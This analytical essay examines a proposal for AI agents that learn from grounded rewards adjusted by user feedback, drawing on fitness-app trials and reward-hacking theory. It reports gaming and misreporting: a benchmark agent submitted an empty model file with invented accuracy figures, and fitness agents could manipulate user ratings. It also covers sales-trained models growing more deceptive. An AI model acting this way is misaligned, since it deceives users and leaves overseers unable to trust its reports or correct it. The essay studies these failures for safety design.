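# Grounded rewards corrected by user feedback as a safety design for AI agents that learn from experience

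## The proposal and the safety claims made for it

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, learn first from text that people wrote and then, in part, from people's ratings of their answers. An experiential agent would learn mainly from the results of its own actions, over months or years. In April 2025 David Silver and Richard Sutton proposed a plan for building such agents in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, a chapter written for the MIT Press book *Designing an Intelligence*. Silver led the work on the Go-playing program AlphaGo at Google DeepMind, and Sutton helped pioneer the trial-and-error training method that AlphaGo used. Their agents would pursue quantities that someone can measure in the world, such as heart rate, exam results or profit, and feedback from users would reshape the goal when the pursuit went wrong. Silver and Sutton offered this mainly as a route to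 more capable AI, but they also argued that it has safety advantages, above all that people could correct a badly chosen goal before it did great harm.

### Reinforcement learning in brief

The training method is reinforcement learning. The agent observes its situation and takes an action. The situation changes, and a reward function turns what happened into a number. Over many rounds, training changes the agent's policy, which is its rule for choosing an action in a given situation, so that it favors actions that bring higher numbers.

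Silver and Sutton use "improve my fitness" as an example of a goal that a user might give an agent. An agent with this goal could run on a phone and read data from the user's watch. It could act by sending messages that suggest a run, remind the user to go to bed or offer encouragement. Its reward could combine the user's resting heart rate, hours of sleep and daily steps. It could also ask the user once a week for a satisfaction rating from one to five.

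Rewards often arrive late. A hard run on Tuesday may disrupt the user's sleep that night and lower the resting heart rate only after two months. An agent that counted only that night's reward would never suggest the run. Many agents therefore also learn a value function, an estimate of how much reward will follow from a given situation, and their policies favor actions that lead to situations of high value. Silver and Sutton want agents to work this way over very long periods, and they accept that a single step may do some short-term harm if it brings a benefit later. This is reasonable, and marathon training works the same way, but it means that a good plan and a bad one can look much the same to the user for the first few weeks.

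A person has to write or train the reward function, and it rarely matches exactly what that person wants. Fitness, for example, cannot be measured directly. Steps, sleep and heart rate are proxies, measurable quantities that stand in for fitness but do not always track it. When an agent earns a high reward through behavior its designer did not want, researchers call it reward hacking, and it can happen without malice. If messages urging the user to pace around the kitchen at midnight raise the step count, training will strengthen those messages, and nothing in the reward calculation will identify this as a mistake.

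### Judging before and measuring after

Silver and Sutton criticize how companies train language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback. In this method, a person rates an answer or picks the better of two, and the model learns to produce answers that people rate highly. For the fitness agent, an expert would grade the proposed exercise plan without anyone doing the exercises. Silver and Sutton call this human prejudgement because the grade comes before the plan has had any consequences.

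Their objection is that learning from raters limits an agent's capability. A rater cannot reward a strategy without seeing its merits, so the agent will not get far past what raters already understand. In their view, going further requires a grounded reward, which is computed from measurements taken after the agent acts. A language tutor could learn from exam results, and an agent looking for stronger materials could learn from tensile strength. They acknowledge that the contrast was never absolute, since by 2025 coding agents were already learning from the results of running their code.

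Silver and Sutton's best evidence comes from mathematics. AlphaProof, a DeepMind system, started from about a hundred thousand formal proofs by human mathematicians, then generated a hundred million more by working with a program that checks proofs. It later reached medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. This is strong evidence for learning from experience, but weaker evidence for using grounded rewards in daily life. A proof that passes the checker is correct, so the reward nearly matches what people want. A reward for walking ten thousand steps, as counted by a watch, can differ much more from what the user wants. Silver and Sutton make a similar point when they explain why the game-playing systems of the 2010s did not carry over to the real world. They say games are closed problems with a single, precise reward, while reality offers many rewards that all seem ill-defined.

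Grounded signals can come from people. A user's own report counts if it describes a consequence, such as how the cake tasted, how bad the headache is, or how tired the exercise left them. The report has to come after the consequence, so a user who follows an exercise plan and reports exhaustion gives a grounded signal, but a trainer who calls the plan too tiring after only reading it has prejudged it. Silver and Sutton compare this with a dog, which learns entirely from experience even though people make up part of that experience.

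The broad definition makes the proposal more sensible, because a fitness agent should be able to take account of sore knees. But it also lets human opinion back in as a source of reward, and an agent can influence a person through flattery or persuasion, which would not work on a heart-rate sensor. Silver and Sutton's list of suggested signals is just as broad. It includes error rates, crop yields, profit, likes, pleasure and power, and they do not try to separate the signals that would be safe to maximize from those that would not.

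### A reward that users can adjust

An agent that maximized one fixed signal would be hard to steer, but people want a general assistant that does what they ask. Silver and Sutton raise this problem and answer it in a couple of paragraphs, which they present as a sketch of one possible approach.

In the sketch, the reward function is a neural network, a mathematical function with many numbers that training can adjust. It takes in the agent's interactions with the user and the environment and outputs a single number as the reward. Since the user's goal is part of the input, one network can serve many goals. For "improve my fitness" it might return some function of heart rate, sleep and steps, and for "help me learn Spanish" it might return exam results. As the agent learns, users report how satisfied they are, and this feedback is used to fine-tune the network.

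The design has two nested learning loops. In the inner loop, the agent changes its behavior to increase the current reward. In the slower outer loop, user feedback changes the reward itself. Silver and Sutton describe this as a bi-level optimization, with user feedback as the top-level goal and grounded signals as the lower-level goal. Part of the appeal is that a small number of ratings might direct a very large amount of learning from sensor data.

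As an invented example, suppose the fitness agent's first reward gives one point for every thousand daily steps and two points for every hour of sleep, and subtracts half a point for each beat per minute of resting heart rate above 60. A user who walks 6,000 steps, sleeps seven and a half hours and has a resting heart rate of 68 scores 6 + 15 − 4 = 17. The agent then finds that it can get the user to take long walks late in the evening. Steps rise to 14,000, sleep drops to six hours, resting heart rate stays at 68, and the score rises to 14 + 12 − 4 = 22. Despite the higher score, the user is worn out and rates the agent two out of five.

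Suppose the outer loop responds by doubling the weight on sleep, to four points an hour. The old routine would score 32 and the late walks 34, so the inner loop would continue the walks. At six points an hour, the old routine would score 47 and the walks 46, and the agent would drift back toward letting the user sleep. A correction in the right direction can therefore be too small to change the agent's behavior. The user's rating of "two" also did not indicate whether the problem was the lost sleep, the walking or the tone of the messages. In the full proposal, a neural network would have to infer that from many ratings.

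In a footnote, Silver and Sutton write that one can also view the same system as having human feedback as its single overall objective, with the reward built from heart rate and sleep as an internal means of reaching it. I think the difference between the two views should matter to a safety engineer.

User satisfaction is usually described as an outside check on the agent, but in the footnote's description it is what the whole system maximizes, and it is only a proxy for having served the user well. Silver and Sutton also suggest giving the agent a world model, a learned predictor of what its actions will cause. A health assistant's model would predict changes in sleep and heart rate, as well as the future conversation with the user. An agent that predicts that conversation well could, in principle, pick the messages that lead to high ratings whether or not they lead to better health. Silver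 and Sutton do not discuss this possibility. They also report no experiment on the two loops and leave open how often users should give feedback and how far one rating should move the reward.

### Three safety claims and the reservations beside them

Silver and Sutton begin their discussion of safety with the risks. Agents that pursue long-term goals on their own for long periods give people fewer chances to step in, which they think demands a high bar of trust. Systems that move away from human data and human ways of thinking may also be harder to interpret. Silver and Sutton state that learning from experience will increase certain safety risks and that the field needs more research, then set out three possible benefits.

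"Welcome to the Era of Experience" first claims that an agent that learns from experience can adapt. When hardware breaks or a pandemic changes how people live, a fixed system may go on doing what it did before, while an agent that keeps learning can adjust. Perhaps more important, the paper argues, the agent could recognize that its behavior is causing people concern, dissatisfaction or distress, and change the behavior to avoid that. But recognizing distress does not by itself give an agent a reason to stop causing it. Even after the fitness agent detects that the user is miserable, it will drop the midnight walks only if that misery lowers its reward, now or in its estimate of the future.

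The claim about adaptation depends on another claim, that the reward function can adapt too. Silver and Sutton argue that people can often correct a misaligned reward step by step, by trial and error. Their example is the paperclip maximizer, a thought experiment from the philosopher Nick Bostrom in which an AI whose only goal is to make paperclips consumes everything to make more of them. Under their design, signs of human concern would modify the reward before paperclip production had used up the Earth's resources. They compare this to the way people set goals for one another and revise them when they notice that somebody is gaming the system or neglecting long-term well-being. They add that, as with human goal-setting, there is "no guarantee of perfect alignment."

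This is the central safety argument, and Silver and Sutton state it fairly modestly, saying "often" and "incrementally" and offering no guarantee. It is a good reply to the older picture of an AI permanently fixed on a goal that someone specified once. But it depends on people noticing problems and reporting them in time, and Silver and Sutton themselves worry that people will have fewer chances to do that when agents act autonomously for long periods. The comparison with human goal-setting also gives limited reassurance. A manager who catches a salesperson gaming a bonus scheme usually understands the trick, and the salesperson can do little to change the manager's judgment. Neither may be true of an agent that is harder to interpret than a person and that talks every day to the user who rates it.

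Finally, Silver and Sutton suggest that the time it takes to learn from physical experience may act as a natural brake on AI self-improvement. A new drug, for example, still has to go through trials, however good the AI that designed it. This brake could only apply where progress depends on slow physical experiments, and AlphaProof produced its hundred million proofs without any.

### Where the proposal stands in late 2026

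Silver and Sutton both now run companies built around learning from experience. Silver's company, the London laboratory Ineffable Intelligence, raised $1.1 billion in April 2026 at a valuation of $5 billion (Kahn, 2026, *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"*). In June it still had no product (Stanciuc, 2026, *AlphaGo's David Silver puts his superintelligence bet on Google Cloud*). Neither man appears to have published a fuller specification of the user-adjusted reward.

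The companies' public statements suggest other priorities. *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, by two of Ineffable's investors, Huang and Lin, describes an agent that uses no human data and learns "in a world built to teach it". It does not mention user feedback, and the agent it describes is very different from an app that learns from one person's sleep. Sutton's company, Oak Lab, is working on a more basic obstacle. In Sequoia Capital's 2026 interview *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, his cofounder Khurram Javed explains that a network that updates itself naively on a single stream of data loses much of what it knew. Developers get around this by pooling data from many users. A fitness agent that learned from one user by continually changing its own network would need a better solution, which Sutton believes is within reach.

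### What the design has to get right

The fitness agent can be safe in the way Silver and Sutton hope only if its signals keep tracking fitness while the agent optimizes them. Step counts may measure activity fairly well among people whom nobody is pressing to walk, but poorly after an agent has spent six months learning how to raise them.

A rating of five has to mean that the agent served the user well. But an agent could also get fives by asking for ratings only on the user's good days, or by persuading the user that exhaustion is a sign of progress. Such feedback manipulation is worse than an ordinary measurement error because the outer loop would strengthen whatever behavior produced the false rating.

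Correction has to arrive in time, and the time available depends on the harm. A user with a sore knee can complain on Sunday and get a gentler exercise plan the next week. But a user with an undiagnosed heart condition may die doing sprints the agent recommended, before giving any feedback.

The outer loop leaves out people who are affected by the agent but give it no feedback. If an agent rewarded on heart rate sends its user running at five every morning, the user may be happy, but the partner who wakes up each time has no say. If the reward were based on profit instead, the people left out could include a company's workers, its competitors and everyone living downstream of its factory.

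All of this also has to stay true as agents become more capable. A weak agent's tricks tend to be crude, and a user who gets a midnight message about pacing the kitchen will probably notice that something is wrong. A stronger agent with the same reward and a better model of the user might raise the numbers in ways the user never thinks to complain about. A weak agent's good record is therefore limited evidence of how a stronger one will behave.

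## Choosing measurable signals for a user's goal

A user who asks an agent to "improve my fitness" has not yet told it what to measure. The user might want to climb stairs without getting out of breath, lower their blood pressure, or prepare for a ten-kilometer run. A designer has to ask what the user would accept as success, then look for something measurable that would change if the user achieved it. That might be heart rate after four flights for the stairs, and is probably the user's time over a shorter distance for the run.

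The designer should start from the user's goal rather than from whatever the watch already records. Steps, sleep and resting heart rate are easy to collect, but they may not be good measures of what this user wants. For each candidate signal, the designer can ask whether it tracks the goal, how soon it responds to the agent's actions, how noisy it is, how easily somebody can fake it, and what part of the goal it misses.

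### When a signal tracks the goal only in past records

A signal can predict the goal well in past data and still be a bad thing to reward. *NudgeRank* (2024) describes a system that sent daily health messages to users of the Healthy 365 app. Over 12 weeks, people who opened no messages walked an average of 2,491 steps a day, and people who opened three or more walked 4,445. Opening messages therefore predicts walking, but this may be because active people are more interested in fitness messages. An agent rewarded for opens would learn to send tempting notifications, much as rewarding clicks and watch time favors tempting videos.

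Medical measurements can have the same problem. *Precision Physical Activity Prescription via Reinforcement Learning for Functional Actions* (Lin, Miao and colleagues, 2026) builds a reward from blood glucose, body mass index (BMI, a measure of weight for height) and blood pressure. Each range of values gets risk points, adapted from a statistical model of survival, and the reward falls as the points add up. Systolic blood pressure, the higher of the two numbers in a reading, gets zero points from 120 up to 170. A user who lowered it from 165 to 125 would gain nothing on that part of the score, and would lose 0.03 by going on to 115. Diastolic pressure, the other number, does earn more when it is lower. A BMI of 30 or above gets 0.03 risk points, while a BMI between 18.5 and 22 gets 0.42.

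This is probably because serious illness often makes people lose weight, so thin people in health records die sooner on average. This doesn't mean that a heavy person who gets thin by exercising is in more danger. Lin and colleagues applied their reward only to past records from 205 people, and checked that the step patterns they recommended were within the range of what participants already did. Those numbers would be much more worrying in a live agent that could influence a user's weight and blood pressure for years.

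### Agents that learned from step counts

The closest real tests of the fitness agent come from health apps that learned from users' step counts. *Personalized HeartSteps* (Liao, Greenewald and colleagues, 2019) presents the algorithm for HeartSteps V2, an app for people with mildly raised blood pressure. Five times a day, the algorithm decided whether to send the user a suggestion to be active. Its reward was the logarithm of the user's Fitbit step count over the next 30 minutes, so going from 100 steps to 200 raised the reward as much as going from 1,000 to 2,000.

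Liao and colleagues reported early results for eight people, who averaged 125 more steps per half-hour window than in their own first week, when they wore the tracker but got no suggestions. Seven walked more and one walked less. This is encouraging, but the pilot was very small and had no control group over the same period. The increase could also have come from the app's other features, such as weekly planning, or from people walking more for a while after installing any new fitness app.

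A much larger trial at Google suggests how misleading it can be to compare users with their own past. *A Personalized Exercise Assistant Using Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Hegde and colleagues, 2026) describes the trial, known as PEARL, which enrolled 13,463 unpaid American Fitbit users who reported walking fewer than 8,000 steps a day. They were randomly split into four groups for 60 days. The control group got no messages from the study. The other three groups got one message a day from the same library, chosen at random for one group, by a fixed rule based on a survey of each person's barriers to exercise for another, and by a learning algorithm for the third. The algorithm had twelve options, each combining one of six themes with a delivery time of 6 a.m. or 3 p.m. Its reward was the percentage change in steps over the following 24 hours, compared with the user's average before the study.

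The control group received no messages from the study, but its average still rose by 390 steps a day in the first month, while the learning group's rose by 676. A before-and-after comparison of the learning group alone would have made all 676 steps look like the agent's effect, even though the control group gained more than half that many without it.

| Learning group's advantage, in steps a day | Month 1 | Month 2 |
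|---|---|---|
| Over no messages | 296 | 210 |
| Over random messages | 218 | 147 |
| Over the fixed rule | 238 | 135 |

All three advantages were statistically significant in the first month. In the second, only the advantage over no messages was significant, and Lee and colleagues had listed that as a secondary comparison. None of their four primary comparisons, all at two months, reached significance. The users started at about 5,600 steps a day, so 210 more is an increase of just under 4%. *NudgeRank* reports that 84,764 people who received its messages took 6.17% more daily steps than people who received none. Messages can probably get people to walk slightly more, but the evidence that a learning agent picks better messages than chance is good for the first month but weak by the second.

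Lee and colleagues think the reward may have contributed to the decline. It covered only the next 24 hours, so a message counted as a success if it got someone walking that day, even if it bored them by the next week. I find this plausible, although the trial didn't test a different reward, and the novelty might have worn off anyway.

PEARL also illustrates the problem of missing data. Only 7,711 of the people enrolled (57%) met the criteria for the main analysis, which included having at least seven days with 500 or more steps in each month. Researchers can allow for missing data in their statistics, but an agent's designer has to decide what reward to assign to a day without data. If the reward calculation skips such days, the agent receives no penalty for annoying its user so much that they stop wearing the watch.

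### Noise, and slower signals

Step counts are also noisy, partly because a wrist tracker can count incidental hand movements as steps. An agent learning from a noisy reward may appear to have discovered something about its user when the pattern arose by chance. Ghosh, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Did we personalize?*, looked for this in later HeartSteps data from 91 users. For 18 of the 63 users with enough usable data, the algorithm seemed to have found a consistent answer, nearly always that suggestions helped. Ghosh and colleagues then simulated the trial 500 times with suggestions that had no effect. About a fifth of the simulated trials produced a more extreme count.

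Still, the algorithm probably did learn something about many of the users. It estimated that suggestions helped 17 of the 18 real users, and no simulated trial produced that many such users. When each user was checked separately, 13 of the 18 had patterns that chance would rarely produce, while the patterns for the other five could easily have been luck. But a designer who looked only at the algorithm's estimates for a single user could not tell whether it had learned something about that person.

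The same group's next trial will use a slower signal that is closer to the goal. *Causal DAG-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Long-Term Physical Activity Maintenance* (Liu, Cho and colleagues, 2026) describes the agent for ADAPT, a trial planned for fall 2026 in which 75 people will use the agent for 36 weeks. The agent's main target is a weekly survey of how being active feels, because people who enjoy exercise seem more likely to keep it up. The survey still counts as a grounded signal.

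Twelve decisions share one weekly survey score, so the agent has to work out which of the twelve messages (or silences) made the difference. People also skip surveys. When a score is missing, the algorithm estimates it from other data, including step counts, and learns from the estimate. Steps therefore get back into the reward whenever users stop answering, which may be when the survey matters most. Lin and colleagues' medical signals are slower still, with users scored every 90 days. If there is no new measurement, the last one is reused, so the reward for a summer of exercise could be based on a glucose reading from the spring.

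### Charging the agent for its messages

Neither steps nor heart rate measures how annoying the agent is. A designer can account for this by subtracting a penalty from the reward for each interruption. Trella, Zhang and colleagues (2022) did this in *Reward Design For An Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithm Supporting Oral Self-Care* for Oralytics, an app that encourages people to brush their teeth. Twice a day, its agent decides whether to send a message, and an electronic toothbrush records how the user brushes afterward.

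The agent's basic score is the number of seconds spent brushing, minus the seconds spent pressing too hard, up to a maximum of 180. Someone who brushes for 130 seconds and presses too hard for 20 of them scores 110. The maximum keeps the agent from encouraging people to brush for too long. Trella and colleagues also considered scoring how evenly people brushed the different parts of the mouth, but left this out because the sensor had captured it in only about 82% of sessions in a pilot study. That was reasonable, but two minutes spent entirely on the front teeth can score as much as two minutes spread across the whole mouth.

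The penalty applies only when the agent sends a message. Trella and colleagues planned to subtract 100 points if the user had been brushing well lately and had received messages more than about half the time, and another 100 if the user had received them more than about 80% of the time, however well they brushed. For a poor brusher who already gets messages at nearly every opportunity, another message is worth sending only if it adds more than 100 seconds of brushing. For a good brusher who gets messages as often, the penalty is 200 points, which is more than the highest possible score, so no message can add enough brushing to offset it.

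In simulations, agents with no penalty for sending messages did worst every time, even though Trella and colleagues judged all the agents on brushing alone. I would not read too much into this, because they had no data on how people respond to messages. They made the simulator assume that users respond less after too many messages, with the same thresholds that trigger the penalty. The result shows that the penalty helps if people tire of messages in roughly that way. The first trial with real users ran from September 2023 to July 2024, according to *SigmaScheduling* (2025), and lasted 70 days for each person.

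HeartSteps V2 measured burden with a running total that rose with each suggestion and then faded. The pilot showed that such a measure can work slowly. One user's response to suggestions began to weaken around July 10, but the algorithm didn't start sending fewer until about July 16. Another user showed no sign of benefiting from suggestions, but the algorithm still sent them with a probability between 20% and 40%.

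### How much room the agents had to cheat

These trials provide little evidence about whether an agent will exploit a step count. HeartSteps and Oralytics could only send a message or stay silent, and PEARL's algorithm chose among twelve kinds of message that behavioral experts had written or approved. Unlike the fitness agent in Silver and Sutton's proposal, none of them could compose a message suggesting that the user wave an arm around while watching television.

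The trials also left out the outer loop, in which user feedback adjusts the reward. PEARL's users rated 92,945 messages with a thumbs up or down, but the algorithm used those ratings as another input for choosing messages and kept the reward fixed.

Industrial control works differently, because engineers can put hard limits on what the agent does. In 2018 Google and DeepMind described a system that ran the cooling in Google's data centers. Every five minutes it read thousands of sensors, predicted how different settings would affect energy use, and chose the settings with the lowest predicted use within safety limits. The data center's own control system checked those settings again before applying them, and human operators could take over at any time. Energy use doesn't show whether the servers are overheating, but a temperature limit guards against that. A fitness agent can have limits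 too, such as three messages a day and none after ten at night, but a limit on how persuasive a message may be is much harder to write, or to check automatically before the message is sent.

Users can also fake their step counts. If stray hand movements add steps, deliberate ones will too, and a user whose employer pays a bonus for walking has a reason to make them. Simple filters catch only the most obvious cases. Lin and colleagues discarded days with fewer than 100 steps or more than 50,000, and later any day above 22,300. This removes readings from broken sensors, and perhaps some real days of hiking, but it doesn't catch someone who shakes the watch until it shows 12,000 steps.

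### Scoring the fitness agent's signals

The scores below are rough judgments for a user in their forties who sits at a desk all day and wants to climb stairs comfortably and have more energy. A competitive cyclist would need a different table.

| Signal | Tracks the goal? | Responds how soon? | Noise | Resistance to faking | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daily steps | Fair | Same day | Moderate: hand movements, days without the watch | Poor: shake the wrist | Effort, strength, sore joints |
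| Hours of sleep | Fair for energy, poor for stairs | Next morning | Moderate: lying still can count as sleep | Poor: lie still | All exercise |
| Resting heart rate | Fair | Weeks or months | Moderate: illness, stress, alcohol | Good, though some medicines lower it | Strength, pain, energy |
| Monthly timed stair climb | Good | Weeks | Moderate: effort varies | Fair: go slowly the first time | Energy during the day |
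| Weekly survey of how exercise feels | Fair: may predict who keeps going | A week or more | High, and often missing | Poor: tick any box | Physical change |
| Weekly satisfaction rating | Fair | A week | High: mood, recent events | Poor: open to flattery | Harm the user can't feel |

It makes more sense to pair signals with different weaknesses than to add up the scores, because speed doesn't make up for a signal being easy to fake. The agent could learn day to day from steps and sleep, which respond quickly, while the designer keeps the stair climb out of the reward and uses it as a check. If steps rise for three months and the climb gets no easier, the step count has probably stopped measuring what the user cares about.

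The last column also shows that none of the sensors would register a knee that hurts more every week, and a cheerful user's satisfaction rating might not reflect it either. The designer should add a direct question about pain after exercise and treat an unanswered question as a reason to ease off the exercise.

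## Testing how hard a signal can be optimized

Goodhart's law holds that a measure tends to stop tracking its target when someone optimizes it. For example, a step count can stop measuring fitness once an agent works to raise it. The law is named after Charles Goodhart, a British economist who observed in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to collapse when policymakers use them for control. Most signals can be optimized to some extent before they stop tracking their targets, so a designer needs to find out how far.

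### How a measure comes apart from its goal

Sometimes the cause is luck. Suppose a designer tries 20 styles of message on 20 groups of users, and every style really adds 200 steps a day. If the measurements have random errors with a standard deviation of 300 steps, the best-looking style will appear to add about 760 steps on average. With 100 styles, it will appear to add about 950. Picking the highest measurement also picks the largest error, which tends to grow as the designer tries more styles. Measuring the winning style again on new users would expose the mistake.

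A second measurement doesn't help when the signal can improve without progress toward the goal. Resting heart rate falls as people get fitter, but it also falls when they take beta blockers, a common kind of heart and blood-pressure drug. An agent that learned to steer users toward the drug would lower their heart rates without making them fitter, and the watch would still measure those rates accurately.

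People and agents can also tamper with the measurement, as when a user shakes the watch. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) describes a software agent that had to train a small prediction model and report its accuracy. The agent read the program that checked submissions and worked out that the program never opened the model. It then submitted an empty file in place of the model, along with invented accuracy figures. In its written reasoning, the agent described this as prioritizing a valid submission because time was short.

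### Ten units of effort

A signal can fail because it leaves something out, even without luck, drugs or cheating. Suppose the fitness agent's user has ten units of effort a week to split among steps, sleep and recovery. Recovery includes rest days and letting a sore knee settle. The true benefit is the sum of the square roots of the three amounts, so each extra unit of effort in an area helps less than the one before. The watch can't measure recovery, so the reward adds up only the square roots for steps and sleep.

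| Steps, sleep, recovery | Reward | True benefit |
|---|---|---|
| 2, 3, 5 | 3.15 | 5.38 |
| 3.33, 3.33, 3.33 | 3.65 | 5.48 |
| 4, 4, 2 | 4.00 | 5.41 |
| 4.5, 4.5, 1 | 4.24 | 5.24 |
| 5, 5, 0 | 4.47 | 4.47 |

The reward rises in every row. The benefit rises with it at first, because this user was walking and sleeping too little, and it peaks when the effort is evenly split. After that, the agent takes effort from recovery, where it would do more good. The early losses are small, and at 4, 4, 2 the user is still slightly better off than at the start. But taking the last unit of effort from recovery lowers the benefit by 0.77, more than four times as much as taking the unit before it.

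Steps and sleep make a good reward in the range covered by the first two rows, so a designer who looked only at those rows would conclude that the reward is good.

### A theorem about incomplete rewards

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, proved that something like this happens to every incomplete reward, given certain assumptions. In their model, a person cares about L features of the world, and their utility rises with each one. Resources are limited, so the features can't all rise forever, and each feature has a minimum value. The agent's reward depends on only J of the features, where J is less than L, and rises with each of those. The agent keeps working until its reward is as close as possible to the highest value the world allows.

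The person's preferences must also meet a condition. For any level of utility, the possible states that are at least that good must form a compact set, one that is closed and bounded. Loosely, pushing the world far enough in any direction must make it either impossible or bad. The condition holds, for example, when benefits and costs add up across features and each feature's benefit per unit of resource shrinks toward zero as the feature grows.

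Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem guarantees that, for any level of utility, however low, fully optimizing the reward will leave the person at or below that level if some omitted feature has a low enough floor. This guarantee does not hold without the compactness condition.

The proof starts from the state with the highest reward among those still acceptable to the person. From there, the agent can reduce a feature that the reward omits and spend the freed resources on one that it includes. This raises the reward, so the states with the highest reward must lie outside the acceptable set.

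In the ten-unit example, the loss stops at about one unit of benefit because recovery can't go below zero. A real user can end up worse off than that, since a stress fracture is worse than a week with no rest days.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give the example of a recommender system whose designer cares about ad revenue, engagement quality, content variety and community well-being. When the reward included only ad revenue and engagement quality, total utility rose for a while and then fell below its starting level. The same happened with every other pair of features.

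The theorem describes the end of a very long optimization process and doesn't establish when the decline begins. An agent that can send only three messages a day may never get near that end. But the theorem does imply that choosing signals carefully won't be enough for an agent that optimizes without limit, unless the designer can list everything the user cares about.

### Updating the reward along the way

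Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also let the person change the reward at regular intervals, which makes their model similar to Silver and Sutton's outer loop. These updates don't help if the agent can do anything between them. The agent might give up an enormous amount of a feature the reward leaves out for a tiny gain in reward, so the only choice that is safe in the worst case is to switch the agent off immediately.

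They therefore assume that the agent is efficient, meaning that it wastes no resources and lowers an omitted feature only to raise one that the reward includes. They also assume that utility is smooth and has diminishing returns. The person should then reward the J features with the highest sensitivity, which is the extra utility from one more unit of resource. Close to the current state, any increase in that reward also increases the person's utility.

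The ten-unit example works the same way. When 2 units of effort go to steps, 3 to sleep and 5 to recovery, a little more effort adds benefit at a rate of 0.35 per unit for steps, 0.29 for sleep and 0.22 for recovery, so leaving recovery out of the reward is the right choice. At an even split, the three rates are equal and the guarantee no longer holds. When the split reaches 4, 4 and 2, the rate for recovery has risen to 0.35 and the other two have fallen to 0.25, so a reward that still covers only steps and sleep is out of date.

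If the person keeps updating the reward, the improvement continues until the most valuable omitted feature matters as much as those in the reward. This only works if the agent changes the world slowly enough that each update arrives before optimizing the old reward starts to do harm. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell add that the agent must not hinder the person's ability to change the reward.

This is probably the best theoretical support for Silver and Sutton's claim that people can correct a reward step by step. But those people have to know which features matter most at the moment, including those that no sensor records. The designer can't learn that from a satisfaction rating of two out of five.

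### Proxies that cannot be hacked

A proxy might be safe to optimize without any updates if raising its expected total can never lower the expected total of the true reward. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse et al., 2022) calls such a proxy unhackable and shows that this requirement is extremely strong. If the agent can use any policy, including policies that choose actions at random, a proxy can be unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards is constant. A constant reward is useless for training because no behavior can raise it.

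The reason is that an expected reward is an average of the rewards for each action, weighted by how often the agent takes it. Suppose an agent can recommend a run, a walk or a rest day. The proxy gives them 10, 9 and 0 points, and the true benefits are 10, 2 and 0. Both rank the options in the same order. If the agent has to make the same recommendation every day, any change that raises the proxy also raises the benefit. But if it starts by recommending runs and rest days equally often, it averages 5 points on both scales. Switching to a walk every day then raises the proxy to 9 and lowers the benefit to 2.

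Skalse and colleagues also prove that useful unhackable pairs always exist when the agent has only a finite set of policies to choose from. This result helps with apps that have short menus, such as the Google trial's twelve kinds of message, because a designer could in principle compare the proxy with a better measure for each fixed way of using the menu. If an agent writes its own messages and adjusts them freely, the designer has no such list to check.

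By this definition, a proxy is hackable even if the possible loss is tiny. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw et al., 2024) uses a threshold that is easier to apply. It starts from a base policy, such as ordinary human driving, under which the proxy and the true reward are correlated. Reward hacking happens when an agent optimized for the proxy gets less true reward than the base policy. In the ten-unit example, if the base is 2, 3, 5, then 4, 4, 2 doesn't count as hacking, even though the benefit is already past its peak, but 5, 5, 0 does. A designer could use this threshold as a floor, but would want to stop optimizing while the true reward is still well above it.

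### Training for sales, votes and engagement

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained language models to win sales, votes and social media engagement, and measured how honest the models remained. Sales and likes are both on Silver and Sutton's list of possible signals.

El and Zou used two small open models, Qwen3-8B from Alibaba and Llama-3.1-8B from Meta. The models wrote sales pitches for electronics sold on Amazon, campaign statements for real candidates and posts about news stories. Each task had 1,024 items for training and 1,024 for testing. For every training item, a model wrote two versions, and 20 simulated people chose between them. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini simulated all 20 from short descriptions of their personalities.

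El and Zou used these choices to train models in two ways. In rejection fine-tuning, the model trained on whichever version the majority preferred. In text feedback, it also learned to predict what the simulated people would say about both versions. A stronger model, GPT-4o, then checked the trained models' messages for false claims and other problems. The table gives the results for text feedback.

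| Task | Model | Win rate against its untrained version | Problem | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | 50.5% | Misrepresentation | 0.91% | 1.27% |
| Sales | Llama | 55.9% | Misrepresentation | 2.28% | 2.60% |
| Elections | Qwen | 53.0% | Disinformation | 5.70% | 7.23% |
| Elections | Qwen | 53.0% | Populist rhetoric | 26.69% | 29.87% |
| Elections | Llama | 54.9% | Disinformation | 5.08% | 6.41% |
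| Elections | Llama | 54.9% | Populist rhetoric | 23.02% | 24.97% |
| Social media | Qwen | 57.5% | Disinformation | 1.66% | 4.79% |
| Social media | Qwen | 57.5% | Encouraging unsafe behavior | 1.60% | 1.86% |
| Social media | Llama | 52.4% | Disinformation | 7.78% | 5.53% |
| Social media | Llama | 52.4% | Encouraging unsafe behavior | 0.98% | 1.37% |

Nine of the ten rates rose, even though the models had instructions to stay truthful. Some of the falsehoods were small. One trained model advertised a watch case as soft silicone when the product description didn't mention silicone, and another raised the death toll of a bombing from 78 to 80. The exception was Llama on social media, where it won more often after training and spread less disinformation.

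El and Zou's abstract makes the pattern look neater than it was. It pairs a 6.3% increase in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but the sales gain came from rejection fine-tuning and the rise in deception came from text feedback. The 14.0% is a relative increase, from 2.28% of pitches to 2.60%, or about three more misleading pitches in a thousand. A difference that small could easily be due to chance in a test of this size. The near-tripling of Qwen's disinformation on social media is much less likely to be due to chance.

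Qwen's sales pitches became more misleading while winning almost no extra sales, so competition for buyers may not fully explain the change. Further training can weaken a model's safety behavior whatever the goal, and comparing trained models with untrained ones can't separate this effect from that of rewarding popularity. A third group, trained on versions picked at random, would help separate the two.

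### What a simulated audience can show

The simulated people were all GPT-4o-mini with different instructions, so they probably shared its biases. If the model is biased toward confident detail, all 20 may reward it. El and Zou repeated the experiment with demographic profiles in place of personality sketches, which helps check whether the results depended on the personalities chosen but would not reveal a bias in the model itself.

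They also checked one result with people. Participants saw pairs of product descriptions, one from Llama after text feedback and one from the untrained model, and said which would make them more likely to buy. Participants chose the trained model's version in 520 of 925 cases, or 56.2%, very close to its win rate with the simulated customers. So the gain in persuasion seems real, at least for sales. The check doesn't show whether people preferred those descriptions because of their false claims.

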